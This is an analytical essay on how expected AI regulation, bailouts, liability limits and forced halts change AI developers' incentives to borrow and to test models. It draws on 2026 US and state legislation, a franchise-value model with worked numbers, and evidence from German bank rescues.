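# Does expected future regulation make AI firms take more risk or less?

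## What the question means: kinds of risk and kinds of intervention

Companies act on the laws they expect as well as on the laws in force. A bank that counts on a government rescue may lend more freely, and a drug maker that fears price controls may hold its prices down before any legislature votes. Economists call such a response, made before the expected rule or rescue takes effect, an *anticipation effect*. A few state laws bind the companies that build the most capable AI systems, members of Congress have put forward three serious bills, and nobody knows what the government would do if a large AI company ran out of money. Whether expected laws and rescues lead these companies to take more risk or less depends on the kind of risk and the kind of intervention.

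A developer at the end of 2026 might have to decide whether to borrow $5 billion or $20 billion for data centres, and whether to test its next model for one month or six before release. Its managers expect the federal government to intervene around the end of 2028, but they are unsure how. If they expect the government to lend to AI companies that run short of cash, the larger loan looks less dangerous. If they expect a licensing system that delays new releases, they may cut testing to get the model out first. Or they may test for six months, because a serious accident in 2027 could bring a harsher law and lose them the licence. The law in 2026 is the same in each case, and only the managers' forecast differs.

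### Financial risk and accident risk

*Financial risk* is the chance that a company cannot pay its debts or that its investors lose their money. *Accident risk* is the chance that a company's AI systems seriously harm people outside the company, for example when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down.

The risk to a developer's lenders and the risk to the public can move in opposite directions. Suppose the developer has $8 billion in cash and spends $8 billion a year more than it earns. To save money, it cuts $2 billion from its annual research budget and shortens testing from six months to one. Its cash now lasts sixteen months instead of twelve, so its lenders are safer. The public is probably less safe because testers have five fewer months to find faults, although less research may also yield a weaker model that can do less damage. If the developer instead borrows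 another $1 billion so that it can delay sales and keep testing, its debts grow while its accident risk falls.

The two kinds of risk are still linked. A bad enough accident can bankrupt the company that caused it, and a company about to run out of cash has a reason to skip tests and ship. But the people exposed are different. Lenders choose to lend, and they and other investors can charge more or withdraw when a firm takes more risk. Economists call this pressure *market discipline*. It limits accident risk only to the extent that accidents cost lenders money. A stranger whose hospital goes offline has no contract with the developer, and so can't charge it more for taking risks.

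Much of the research on expected rescues concerns banks and measures loans, defaults and borrowing costs. A finding that protected banks lend to riskier customers is informative about how much an AI company might borrow, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the company would test a model.

### Four interventions a company may expect

The state may rescue a company financially by lending to it, buying its shares or guaranteeing its debts. A *backstop* is a public promise or shared expectation that the state will cover losses above some point. It is an *implicit guarantee* if no law makes the promise but lenders or managers believe in it anyway. The usual worry is *moral hazard*, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A government can try to prevent this by announcing that it will never bail anyone out, but it cannot keep that promise once breaking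 it has become the better choice, and in the middle of a crisis a rescue may well look better than a collapse. This problem is called *time inconsistency*. An expected rescue can affect risk-taking in both directions. It encourages borrowing because lenders stop charging for the full risk, but it can also encourage caution because a firm that expects to survive a bad year has more future profit to protect. A firm's *franchise value* is the present value of the profits it will earn if it survives and will lose if it fails.

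The state may also help a developer after an accident, by limiting the damages it owes to victims or by paying part of them from public funds. Either measure makes an accident cheaper for the company and so weakens its reason to take care. How much depends on what the company could have paid without help. A firm worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of them does not fully deter it. A legal limit of $15 billion would change nothing for that firm, but a limit of $2 billion would save it $8 billion. If the state demands inspections or insurance in exchange for the limit, the company may end up more careful than before.

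Most people use "AI regulation" to mean binding safety rules, such as compulsory tests, audits, incident reports and licences. A company that expects these rules may build the required safeguards early, when it can do so cheaply, or may rush to release products before it needs permission. Much depends on the *transition period*, the time between the announcement of a rule and the date it binds, and on *grandfathering*, which exempts products or activities that existed before a cut-off date or gives them longer to comply.

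Finally, the state may take a company over or order it to stop, which threatens the franchise value itself. If owners expect to lose the business in two years whatever they do, they have little reason to protect its long-term reputation and a strong reason to earn what they can now. But if they expect a halt only after dangerous conduct, they have a reason to avoid such conduct. Compensation also matters, because a government that buys a failing company at a generous price in effect rescues its shareholders. Time inconsistency can weaken the threat of a takeover or halt, as it weakens the promise of no bailouts, because a government may be unwilling to shut down a model that hospitals and banks have come to rely on.

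Forced halts are no longer purely theoretical. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The executive branch has already held back a release without such a law. OpenAI announced in 2026 that, at the government's request, it would at first open its newest models only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, cites that report and concludes that the episode made government approval a formal practice. "Formal" seems strong for a request that OpenAI could in principle have refused, but a developer would be unwise to assume that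 it alone will choose its next release date.

One law can combine several of these interventions. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, contains safety standards, a power to halt models and a liability regime that would make accidents more expensive for developers. A company that thinks the bill is likely to pass faces several incentives, which may conflict.

### What an expectation consists of

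Companies that expect regulation may differ in how likely they think it is, when they expect it and what they think it will require, and a change in any of these can change what a company does. For example, there is no reason to think that a 90 percent chance of a mild reporting duty in 2027 would have the same effect as a 10 percent chance of a forced halt in 2030.

The expected content of regulation can change quickly, as the FRONTIER Act shows. When its sponsors introduced the bill in July 2026, Representative Scott Peters praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Obernolte, 2026). By early December, the revised bill and its two main rivals all left stronger state laws in force, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer that had spent the summer preparing for a single national rulebook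 would have had to reconsider its plans within five months.

Dates are also hard to pin down, because a law can pass before it binds companies. A summary of the July version from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) gives 180-day deadlines for three sets of detailed rules, including the minimum requirements for the safety plans that developers would have to write. When such a law passed, developers would know that duties were coming but not exactly what they were.

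People connected with the same company may also expect different things. Its directors may think a rescue unlikely while its lenders think it nearly certain. The interest rate depends on what the lenders believe, so an implicit guarantee can make borrowing cheap even for managers who do not believe in it. Time horizons also differ. A bank that has made a seven-year loan has to care about what the government does in 2030. A manager who can sell her shares in 2027 may care much less about a rule that takes effect in 2029, even if she is sure it is coming.

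All this makes anticipation effects hard to measure. The standard method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a state announces a law for developers above a certain size. The large developers then lengthen their tests from ten weeks to fourteen, and the small ones from ten weeks to eleven. The estimated effect of the announcement is the difference between the two changes, three weeks, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A researcher who instead measures from the date the law takes effect counts the early response as part of the "before" period, and may conclude that the law did little when companies had already adjusted.

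Such a comparison is hard to make well in AI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and the same laws cover most of them. A smaller firm that expects to grow past the size threshold may also change its behavior. Banking and medicine have many more firms and decades of records, so the better measurements come from those fields.

### The law in December 2026

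California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models.

Only California's law, SB 53, is already in force. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered,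 so if the law changes conduct, the fine is unlikely to be the main reason. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audit requirement begins in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025 and imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Other parts, such as the requirements for AI inside regulated products like medical devices, take effect later.

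The United States has no comparable federal statute. The three main proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues show that the proposals differ in how much they would require of developers.

| Proposal | Main demand on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
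| FRONTIER Act | Checks by independent verification organisations; no binding federal safety standards | First version introduced in July; revised in November |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft published on 2 December |

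The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capability. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would apply from January 2029.

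None of the three is close to enactment. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the original version as pending in a House committee in September, and one of that version's two lead sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act has a single Republican backer. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next. Democrats will control the next Congress, which improves the odds of a vote, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

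The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order provides for voluntary government review of frontier models before release, though a group of senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that many questions about how the review would work remained open. At the White House in September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" based on independent audits and internal controls. The news editor Joe Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as continued self-regulation.

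The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

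## How an expected intervention enters a firm's decision: a model with numbers

A company that borrows heavily or cuts testing earns more this year but is more likely to fail and lose its future profits. An expected law or rescue can change either the immediate gain or the expected future loss. *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011) uses a small model of this choice to estimate whether German banks took more risk because they expected to be rescued. Most of the model's main equation also applies to other companies.

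In the model, a bank first chooses how risky to be. Chance then determines whether it falls into distress, meaning it cannot survive without help. If it does, the regulator either rescues it or lets it close. The bank does not know what the regulator will do, but it can estimate the odds from past rescues.

### The firm's choice

Let z be the level of risk the firm chooses and P(z) the chance of distress, which rises with z. Let π be the chance that the state rescues a firm in distress. W is the firm's franchise value, counting only profits after this year. The firm picks the z that makes this sum as large as possible:

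current profit + [1 − P(z)(1 − π)] × W

The square bracket is the chance of survival, because a firm closes only if it falls into distress and nobody rescues it.

Dam and Koetter's equation contains no fines or damages. To cover regulation, we can add a penalty F that the firm pays whenever distress or an accident occurs, whether or not the state rescues it. The firm then subtracts P(z) × F from the sum above. Treating distress and an accident as one event is a simplification.

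For a worked example, let current profit be 20z and let P(z) be z²/2, so that each further step of risk is more dangerous than the one before. A little more z brings in profit at a rate of 20 and costs the firm z × [(1 − π)W + F] in expected losses. The firm stops where the two are equal:

z = 20 / [(1 − π)W + F]

The expression in brackets is the firm's stake, the amount it expects to lose if things go wrong. Doubling the stake halves z and cuts the chance of distress to a quarter of its previous level.

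| What the firm expects | π | W | F | Best z | Chance of distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 2% |
| A possible rescue | 50% | 100 | 0 | 0.4 | 8% |
| The same rescue, and doubled future profits | 50% | 200 | 0 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Rules that halve future profits | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.4 | 8% |
| A penalty | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Rules that halve future profits, and a penalty | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.9% |

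These inputs keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real company. The formula also gives impossible results at extreme values, such as a 200 percent chance of distress when the chance of rescue is 90 percent, W is 100 and there is no penalty. Dam and Koetter rule out such results by assuming that the best choice lies between the extremes. They also argue that no bank can be certain of a rescue, because the regulator decides partly on information that the bank does not have.

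### Rescue, moral hazard and the value effect

The second row of the table shows ordinary moral hazard. A 50 percent chance of rescue halves the stake, and the chance of distress rises from 2 percent to 8 percent. Since the state saves half of the firms in distress, 4 percent of firms close, twice as many as with no safety net.

But a promise of rescue may also raise W, which pushes the stake back up. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, called this the *value effect* and showed that it can more than outweigh moral hazard. In the third row, the promise doubles W and the two effects cancel. They cancel whenever W grows by a factor of 1/(1 − π), so W must grow by a quarter if the chance of rescue is 20 percent, and tenfold if it is 90 percent. The value effect is therefore least likely to keep a firm careful when rescue is nearly certain.

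Even doubling W would be difficult. Suppose the firm expects every year to be like this one and discounts future profits at 2 percent a year, the rate that makes W equal 100 when no rescue is expected. If it now expects an even chance of rescue in every future year as well as this one, W rises to about 141, because the firm can earn more by taking more risk without closing any more often. The chance of distress is then 4 percent. To raise W to 200 and return the chance of distress to 2 percent, the promise of rescue would also have to cut the firm's borrowing costs by 2 a year, half of its original annual profit of 4.

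Levy Yeyati and Cordella consider a narrower promise than a general safety net. The central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in specified circumstances, such as a severe shock to the whole economy, which no single bank can prevent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a recession that would close the firm however careful it was. Caution then protects only 80 of the 100, so the firm chooses a z of 0.25 and its chance of getting into trouble through its own fault is 3.1 percent. If the state promises to rescue firms that would close only because of the recession, caution protects the full 100 again and that chance falls back to 2 percent, even if W does not rise.

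*Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) applies the same reasoning to banks whose failures can cause other banks to fail. It compares such a bank to an airline passenger who has little reason to watch his cholesterol if the plane is likely to crash. A rescue that stops one bank's failure from spreading gives the others a reason to manage their own loans carefully. Such a rescue reduces risk overall only if failures are likely to spread and the failed bank's owners get little money from it.

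All of this depends on the government keeping its terms, which Dam and Koetter rule out because of time inconsistency. A promise to help only the victims of a recession then becomes a promise to help any large firm, and the second row of the table applies. An AI developer might reasonably call a collapse in AI investment an outside shock, but during it officials would struggle to tell the companies it had ruined from those that had borrowed recklessly beforehand.

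The effect of a rescue also depends on how lenders set their prices. In *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*, Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016) distinguish lenders who see each change in a bank's risk and charge for it from lenders who charge for the average risk they expect. A guarantee removes the first group's pressure on the bank to limit its risk. With the second group, it mostly just lowers the bank's borrowing costs, which leaves the bank with more profit to protect. So guarantees increase risk when the first group holds enough of the bank's debt, and can reduce it otherwise.

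If watchful lenders take a quarter of the reward for risk in the worked example, current profit is 15z instead of 20z, and the chance of distress without a guarantee is 1.1 percent. A guarantee with a 50 percent chance of rescue halves the stake and also restores the full 20z, so W would have to reach 267 to keep the firm as safe as it was without the guarantee.

Two other results in that paper make a rescue look more dangerous. Saving shareholders or managers always worsens incentives, because they control the risk. And a bank that can freely choose how much to borrow will borrow more when it expects a rescue, which increases risk regardless of how much its lenders can observe. AI developers face no limit on borrowing comparable to the legal limits on banks, so an expected rescue seems more likely to increase their financial risk than to reduce it.

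### Rules that take away profits and rules that punish

The franchise value argument began with a puzzle about American deposit insurance. The government charged every bank the same rate however risky its loans were, which should have encouraged banks to take risks from the start. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that growing competition had reduced the value of banks' future profits and that they had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital.

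The table can reproduce this history. A bank with an even chance of rescue runs a 2 percent risk of distress while its future is worth 200, and the safety net looks harmless. When competition cuts that value, W, to 100, the risk rises to 8 percent, although the chance of rescue has not changed.

Regulation can reduce W just as competition can. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz showed, ten years after Keeley's paper, that even a rule designed for safety can have this effect (*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*). A capital requirement makes a bank's owners put more of their own money at risk, which works like a higher F. It also makes the bank less profitable, which lowers W and encourages gambling. They recommended combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit interest rates, which stops banks from competing away their future profits. After several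 American banks failed in 2023, the San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) argued that the fear of losing franchise value could discourage risk-taking.

If no rescue is available, a new rule reduces risk only when the penalty it adds is larger than the future profit it removes. A rule that removes 50 of W and adds a penalty of 30 leaves a stake of 80, and the risk rises from 2 percent to 3.1 percent. If the penalty is 100 instead, the risk falls to 0.9 percent. For an AI developer, New York's fines would make F very small. A licensing system that delayed every release by several months might remove much of W, unless it also kept competitors out, making the licence valuable.

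### Borrowing and testing as separate choices

Modeling financial distress and accidents separately changes some of these results. Suppose the firm decides how much to borrow and how much testing to skip, and each decision has the same rewards and dangers as z. The state might rescue a firm that runs out of money but would let one close after a serious accident. With a W of 100, an even chance of a financial rescue raises the risk of distress from 2 to 8 percent and leaves accident risk at 2 percent. If the promise of rescue also doubles W, the risk of distress returns to 2 percent and accident risk falls to 0.5 percent, because the firm has twice as much to lose from an accident and no prospect of help after one.

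An expected bailout could therefore encourage a developer to both borrow more and test more. This would not hold if the government were also likely to save the developer after an accident, or if the larger debts left the developer too little cash to pay for tests.

### When profits fall before penalties start

A rule can affect W and F at different times. Suppose Congress passes a law that will halve the firm's future profits and impose a penalty of 100 for accidents, starting next year. W drops to 50 as soon as the law passes, because the firm's future is worth less. The penalty hasn't started yet, so this year the firm has less to lose than before, and its risk is 8 percent. From next year, its risk is about 0.9 percent.

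The law makes the firm safer in the end, but the year of waiting adds 6 percentage points of risk and each later year removes only 1.1, so it would take more than five years to make up the difference. A longer wait is worse, because a firm that spends four years at 8 percent a year has a 28 percent chance of at least one episode of distress, compared with 8 percent for a firm that stays at 2 percent a year.

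*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) studies a case with a four-year wait, that of the Landesbanken, large German banks owned by federal states and local savings banks. In July 2001 Germany and the European Commission agreed to end the state guarantee on these banks' debts, but let the banks go on issuing guaranteed bonds until July 2005. Market discipline here corresponds to F. The banks' expected profits fell when the agreement was announced, but buyers of their bonds had no new reason to worry about risk until the guarantee ended. Fischer and colleagues therefore predicted that the banks would take more risk in the meantime.

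A government can avoid the gap by also holding firms responsible for their conduct before the start date. If a firm expects the regulator to impose the same penalty next year for an accident this year, the firm includes F in its calculation now, and the risk immediately falls to 0.9 percent.

### What the model takes for granted

The formula assumes that the firm cares about its future. A manager who plans to sell her shares soon may count only half of W, and she will choose an 8 percent risk if she expects no law or rescue. If she then expects rules to halve future profits, her stake falls to 25 and the risk rises to 32 percent. A manager who cared only about this year would ignore the promised rescue and the threat to future profits, and only an immediate penalty would restrain her.

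The penalty's effect also depends on how likely the firm thinks the rule is. If it sees a 10 percent chance of the penalty of 100, it behaves as if F were 10 and runs a risk of 1.7 percent instead of 0.5. Only the probability multiplied by the penalty matters in this model, so a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 1,000 would deter the firm as much as a certain penalty of 100, provided the firm could pay 1,000. A firm that could pay only 25 would choose a risk of 1.3 percent, rather than 0.5, even if the penalty of 100 were certain.

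Managers and lenders may disagree about whether the firm would be rescued. If only the lenders expect a rescue, loans cost the firm 2 less a year, which raises W to about 160. The managers still treat distress as fatal, so they have more to lose and the risk falls to 0.8 percent. If only the managers expect a rescue, they have no cheap loans to protect, and the risk rises to 8 percent, or to 4 percent if they expect the same protection every year. The comparison understates the risk when lenders expect a rescue, because it leaves out the extra debt that cheap loans encourage. Still, evidence that lenders expect a rescue does not by itself show that managers are behaving recklessly.

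Finally, the firm in the model acts alone. Dam and Koetter assume that each bank ignores what its peers do, so they can treat π as a number that no single bank can change. This assumption is hard to accept for the AI industry, which has only a handful of leading companies.

### Collective moral hazard

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, model banks whose chance of rescue depends on how many of them need it. Each bank decides how much to invest and how much cash to keep for emergencies. In a crisis, the central bank can help by cutting interest rates. The cut affects the whole economy, and some of the damage it does, such as the financing of worthless projects, is the same however many banks need help. The central bank therefore has a reason to act only when many banks are in trouble.

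This can produce two different outcomes under the same laws, depending on what banks expect. If they expect no help, they keep enough cash to survive a crisis, and the central bank has no reason to intervene. If they expect help, they invest more and keep no spare cash. When the crisis comes, the central bank rescues them to prevent a collapse, at least if they are large enough to justify the cost.

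Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." The worked example shows the same pattern. Suppose the state never rescues a firm that fails alone but gives firms that fail together an even chance of rescue. A cautious firm, with a z of 0.2, is worth 102 in current and expected future profits. If it alone raises z to 0.4, its value falls to 100. If all the others have made the same risky bet, it is worth 104 when it joins them.

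Firms then want to fail at the same time as their competitors. In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks concentrate their risks on the same events because help arrives when many banks are in trouble at once. In standard finance theory, by contrast, a firm gains by being different, because investors value a business that does well when others do badly. Splitting large banks into small ones would not change the model's result, since many small banks can make the same bet as a few large ones. It would help only if a large bank's failure put more pressure on the government, relative to its size, than a small bank's. Farhi and Tirole propose requiring banks to hold enough cash to get through a crisis, so that the central bank does not need to rescue them.

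AI developers could end up in a similar position if they all borrowed against the same forecast of demand. A government might let one company fail for misjudging its market, but would find it harder to let all of them fail at once. Similarly, if every leading model had the same dangerous fault, a regulator reluctant to switch off one widely used model would be even more reluctant to switch off all of them.

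One firm's accident can also affect other firms when no rescue is involved. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski note that a car maker's bankruptcy is an opportunity for its competitors, while a bank's can threaten the whole industry. A serious AI accident might be more like the bank's failure, because the government could respond by halting every developer. If a firm sees a 20 percent chance that a competitor's accident will close it down, the future profits it can expect from avoiding an accident of its own fall from 100 to 80, as in the recession example, and it chooses a risk of 3.1 percent instead of 2 percent.

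## Expected rescue: the evidence from banks

In theory, an expected rescue can make a firm more reckless or more careful. Most of the evidence on which effect is stronger comes from banks, because many of them have needed help and there are good records of who received it.

To test whether expecting rescue makes banks take more risk, researchers look for something that changes a bank's chance of rescue but gives it no other reason to change its lending. Comparing rescued banks with other banks would prove little, because a rescued bank may have got into trouble through bad luck rather than recklessness.

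### Regional politics and German rescues

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) uses German state politics to study how the expectation of a bailout affects banks' risk-taking. The data cover 1995 to 2006. Their earlier working paper, the source of the model in the previous section, describes the data in more detail. In an average year, about 8 percent of banks were in distress. Roughly three-quarters of these received new capital, and the rest had to merge with another bank.

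Politics influenced which banks got the money. In a state election year, a troubled bank was 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to receive it. Rescues were also more common under conservative state governments with a large lead over the opposition. Dam and Koetter used these patterns, along with past rescues in the same state and differences between regional supervisors, to estimate every bank's chance of rescue, including banks that never needed one. They then checked whether banks with a higher chance of rescue became distressed more often, allowing for differences in size, profits, bad loans and the local economy.

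In the published version, a rise of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue increases a bank's probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. In the working paper, the probability of distress rises from 6.2 to 9.9 percent when the expected chance of rescue rises from about 38 to 89 percent.

This effect is substantial but far smaller than the formula in the previous section implies. Under the formula, the same change in expectations would make distress more than thirty times as likely if future profits stayed the same and there were no penalties. Real banks have supervisors who limit what they can do, and their managers may lose their jobs even if the bank survives.

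Dam and Koetter's results concern rescues by the industry more than rescues by taxpayers, because banking associations supplied the money through their own insurance funds. Their method also assumes that state politics affects a bank's risk only by changing its odds of rescue. This could be wrong if politicians on a bank's board push it to lend to favoured local firms. But the estimated effect gets larger when Dam and Koetter leave out the government-owned savings banks, where such pressure should be strongest.

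Cooperative banks, which belong to their depositors, account for most of the result. Dam and Koetter found no effect among publicly incorporated banks, which make up only 4 percent of the sample. They plausibly attribute this to the small number of such banks, but an AI developer with outside shareholders has more in common with those banks than with a cooperative.

By contrast, a 2016 study by Berger, Bouwman, Kick and Schaeck, cited in *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (Berger, Roman and Sedunov, 2017), found that German banks took less risk after receiving capital support. The two findings could both be right. A bank that expects help in a future crisis has a reason to take more risk now, while a bank that has just received help has more capital to lose and probably a supervisor watching it closely. Dam and Koetter's evidence is more relevant to how firms respond to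 an intervention they only expect.

### Which supervisory measures curb moral hazard

The working paper also examines the actions that BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, took against individual banks. BaFin could issue a warning, restrict a bank's business (by forbidding new loans, for example), fine the bank or its managers, or take other measures against the managers. These included rejecting appointments, narrowing a manager's duties and installing a supervisory officer.

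Action against managers weakened the link between expected rescue and distress, and reduced the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points. Fines reduced it by 0.45 points, although for many banks the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. Warnings and business restrictions did not measurably weaken the link.

Dam and Koetter conclude that action against managers works best and that fines help less. But this ranking depends on how they measure risk. When they replaced distress with other measures, such as the share of bad loans, fines still helped on almost all of them, but action against managers helped on none, so the case for fines looks at least as strong as the case for action against managers. BaFin also chose which banks to punish and fined few, so some of the apparent effect may reflect the kind of bank it picked.

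It makes sense that fines would work where warnings fail. A bank that is rescued from closure still has to pay its fines, and a manager who expects to be removed gains little from the bank's survival. A warning gives neither the bank nor its managers a reason to take less risk unless they expect something worse to follow.

### One German agreement, two outcomes

Until 2001, public owners in Germany had to keep the savings banks and the Landesbanken solvent and guarantee their debts. The savings banks are local lenders with average assets of about €1.8 billion. The Landesbanken are much larger regional banks that lend to companies and sell bonds to investors. In December 1999, private banks complained to the European Commission that the guarantees were an unfair subsidy. The agreement to end them came in July 2001, well ahead of schedule. Existing debts stayed guaranteed, as did debts issued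 during the four-year transition period that fell due by the end of 2015.

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, studied the savings banks, using the accounts of almost 88,000 of their business customers. Fischer and colleagues studied the Landesbanken, using 1,578 large loans to German firms, mostly made jointly by several banks. Both teams judged borrowers by a score based on items such as profits, sales and working capital, with a higher score meaning a safer borrower. The two formulas differ, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable.

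| | Savings banks | Landesbanken |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Customers' deposits | Bonds and other market borrowing |
| Average borrower's assets | €1.6 million | €3.5 billion |
| Borrowers' score after the agreement | Up 7.5 percent | Down 0.52 points relative to other banks' borrowers |
| Interest margin on loans | Up 0.46 percentage points | Down 0.27 to 0.66 points relative to other banks |
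| Volume | Average loan 17.2 percent smaller | Bond sales rose and peaked in early 2005 |

The savings banks became more cautious. They cut off their riskiest borrowers, set stricter standards for new borrowers and charged the remaining borrowers more, even though these were safer. Banks that had made the riskiest loans under the guarantee changed the most.

Germany went into recession in 2002, which might have made any bank more careful, so Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks with 877 others that had never had the guarantee. On a measure of each bank's own distance from insolvency, the savings banks improved from 3.18 to 3.68 while the others fell from 4.26 to 3.62. More than half of the relative improvement came from the other banks getting worse, which may only mean that the recession hit them harder. But the savings banks also became safer themselves, even though the average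 loan applicant was probably getting riskier.

In December 2003, the savings banks' support fund announced that riskier banks would have to pay higher contributions, which could have encouraged caution even on their own. But the savings banks had already reduced their risk between 2001 and 2003, so the higher contributions cannot explain the whole change.

The savings banks' share of business lending, normally about 22 percent, rose by roughly 1.5 points in 1999 and 2000, before the agreement, and then fell back. Gropp and colleagues suggest that this might have been a response to the coming loss of the guarantee. If the banks were rushing to lend while the guarantee lasted, comparing later years with these would exaggerate how cautious the banks became. The main results held when the researchers left out 2000 and 2001, but that check still includes 1999.

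The Landesbanken did the opposite, lending to weaker firms after the agreement without charging for the extra risk. Before it, their borrowers were about as risky as those of other banks and paid similar interest. The Landesbanken also kept a larger share of each loan than before, relative to other banks, so they were not simply passing the risk on. Firms that borrowed from them after 2001 continued to weaken over the next four years, compared with other banks' customers.

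Fischer and colleagues found that the Landesbanken facing larger downgrades when the guarantee ended moved further towards risky borrowers and stocked up on guaranteed debt. Credit ratings fell by four to six notches at four of the banks in the sample and by two or three at the other four. At a steady pace, a bank would issue twice as much debt in four years as in two. Bayern LB issued 14 times as much public debt in the four years after the agreement as in the two years before it, and Sachsen LB almost 16 times as much.

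Some of the money apparently went into asset-backed commercial paper. To issue it, a bank sets up a separate company that buys mortgages and other loans with money borrowed for a month or less at a time. The bank promises to provide the money if investors stop lending. At the end of 2006, Sachsen LB's exposure to such companies was €25 billion, or 37 percent of its total assets. From 2007 on, several Landesbanken needed rescuing.

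This evidence is weaker than the evidence on loans. The Landesbanken already backed 6.0 percent of the world's asset-backed commercial paper in 2000, before the agreement, and 8.4 percent in 2006. The whole market doubled over that period, so the amount they backed would have doubled even if their share had stayed the same.

### Why the two groups reacted differently

The agreement gave both groups the same four-year transition period, so the delay alone cannot explain what the Landesbanken did. The groups differed in how much future profit they lost and in how soon anyone had a reason to restrain them.

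The Landesbanken relied on selling highly rated bonds to borrow at low interest rates, so they faced the gap described in the previous section between lost profits and later penalties. Some of the guaranteed bonds they sold before July 2005 were not due for another ten years, which delayed market discipline until well after the guarantee officially ended.

The savings banks lost much less. They got about 60 percent of their funding from deposits, which remained insured, and they kept their local customers. But they could now become insolvent, which had been practically impossible under the old law. In the model's terms, their chance of rescue fell while the value of surviving stayed roughly the same, which should lead them to take less risk. They also had fewer opportunities to gamble, since each bank served its own district and had almost no off-balance-sheet business.

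Gropp and colleagues think pressure from investors mattered more. In the twelve weeks after the agreement, the extra interest that investors demanded on savings bank bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, with no significant change for other banks. The increase is hard to interpret because bonds already on the market kept their guarantee. The savings banks did later raise more of their money from deposits and less from investors sensitive to risk. But that shift may reflect prudent managers preparing for the loss of the guarantee as much as pressure from investors.

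A rival explanation is that the Landesbanken gambled because they still expected a rescue, and the rescues that began in 2007 proved them right. They were large, the states still owned them, and many people may have assumed that the government would save them whatever the agreement said. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker implicit guarantee replaced the explicit one. Each savings bank, by contrast, was small enough to fail, so it had to take the new law seriously.

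The differences among the Landesbanken suggest that a surviving guarantee was not the only cause of their risk-taking. If it had been the main cause, the banks with the strongest remaining support should have taken the most risk. Those banks would presumably have kept higher ratings, yet the banks that took the most risk were those whose ratings fell furthest. The loss of franchise value explains this pattern better. But eight banks are too few to be conclusive, and both causes could have operated together, since a bank that has lost its future profits and still expects a rescue has the strongest reason to gamble.

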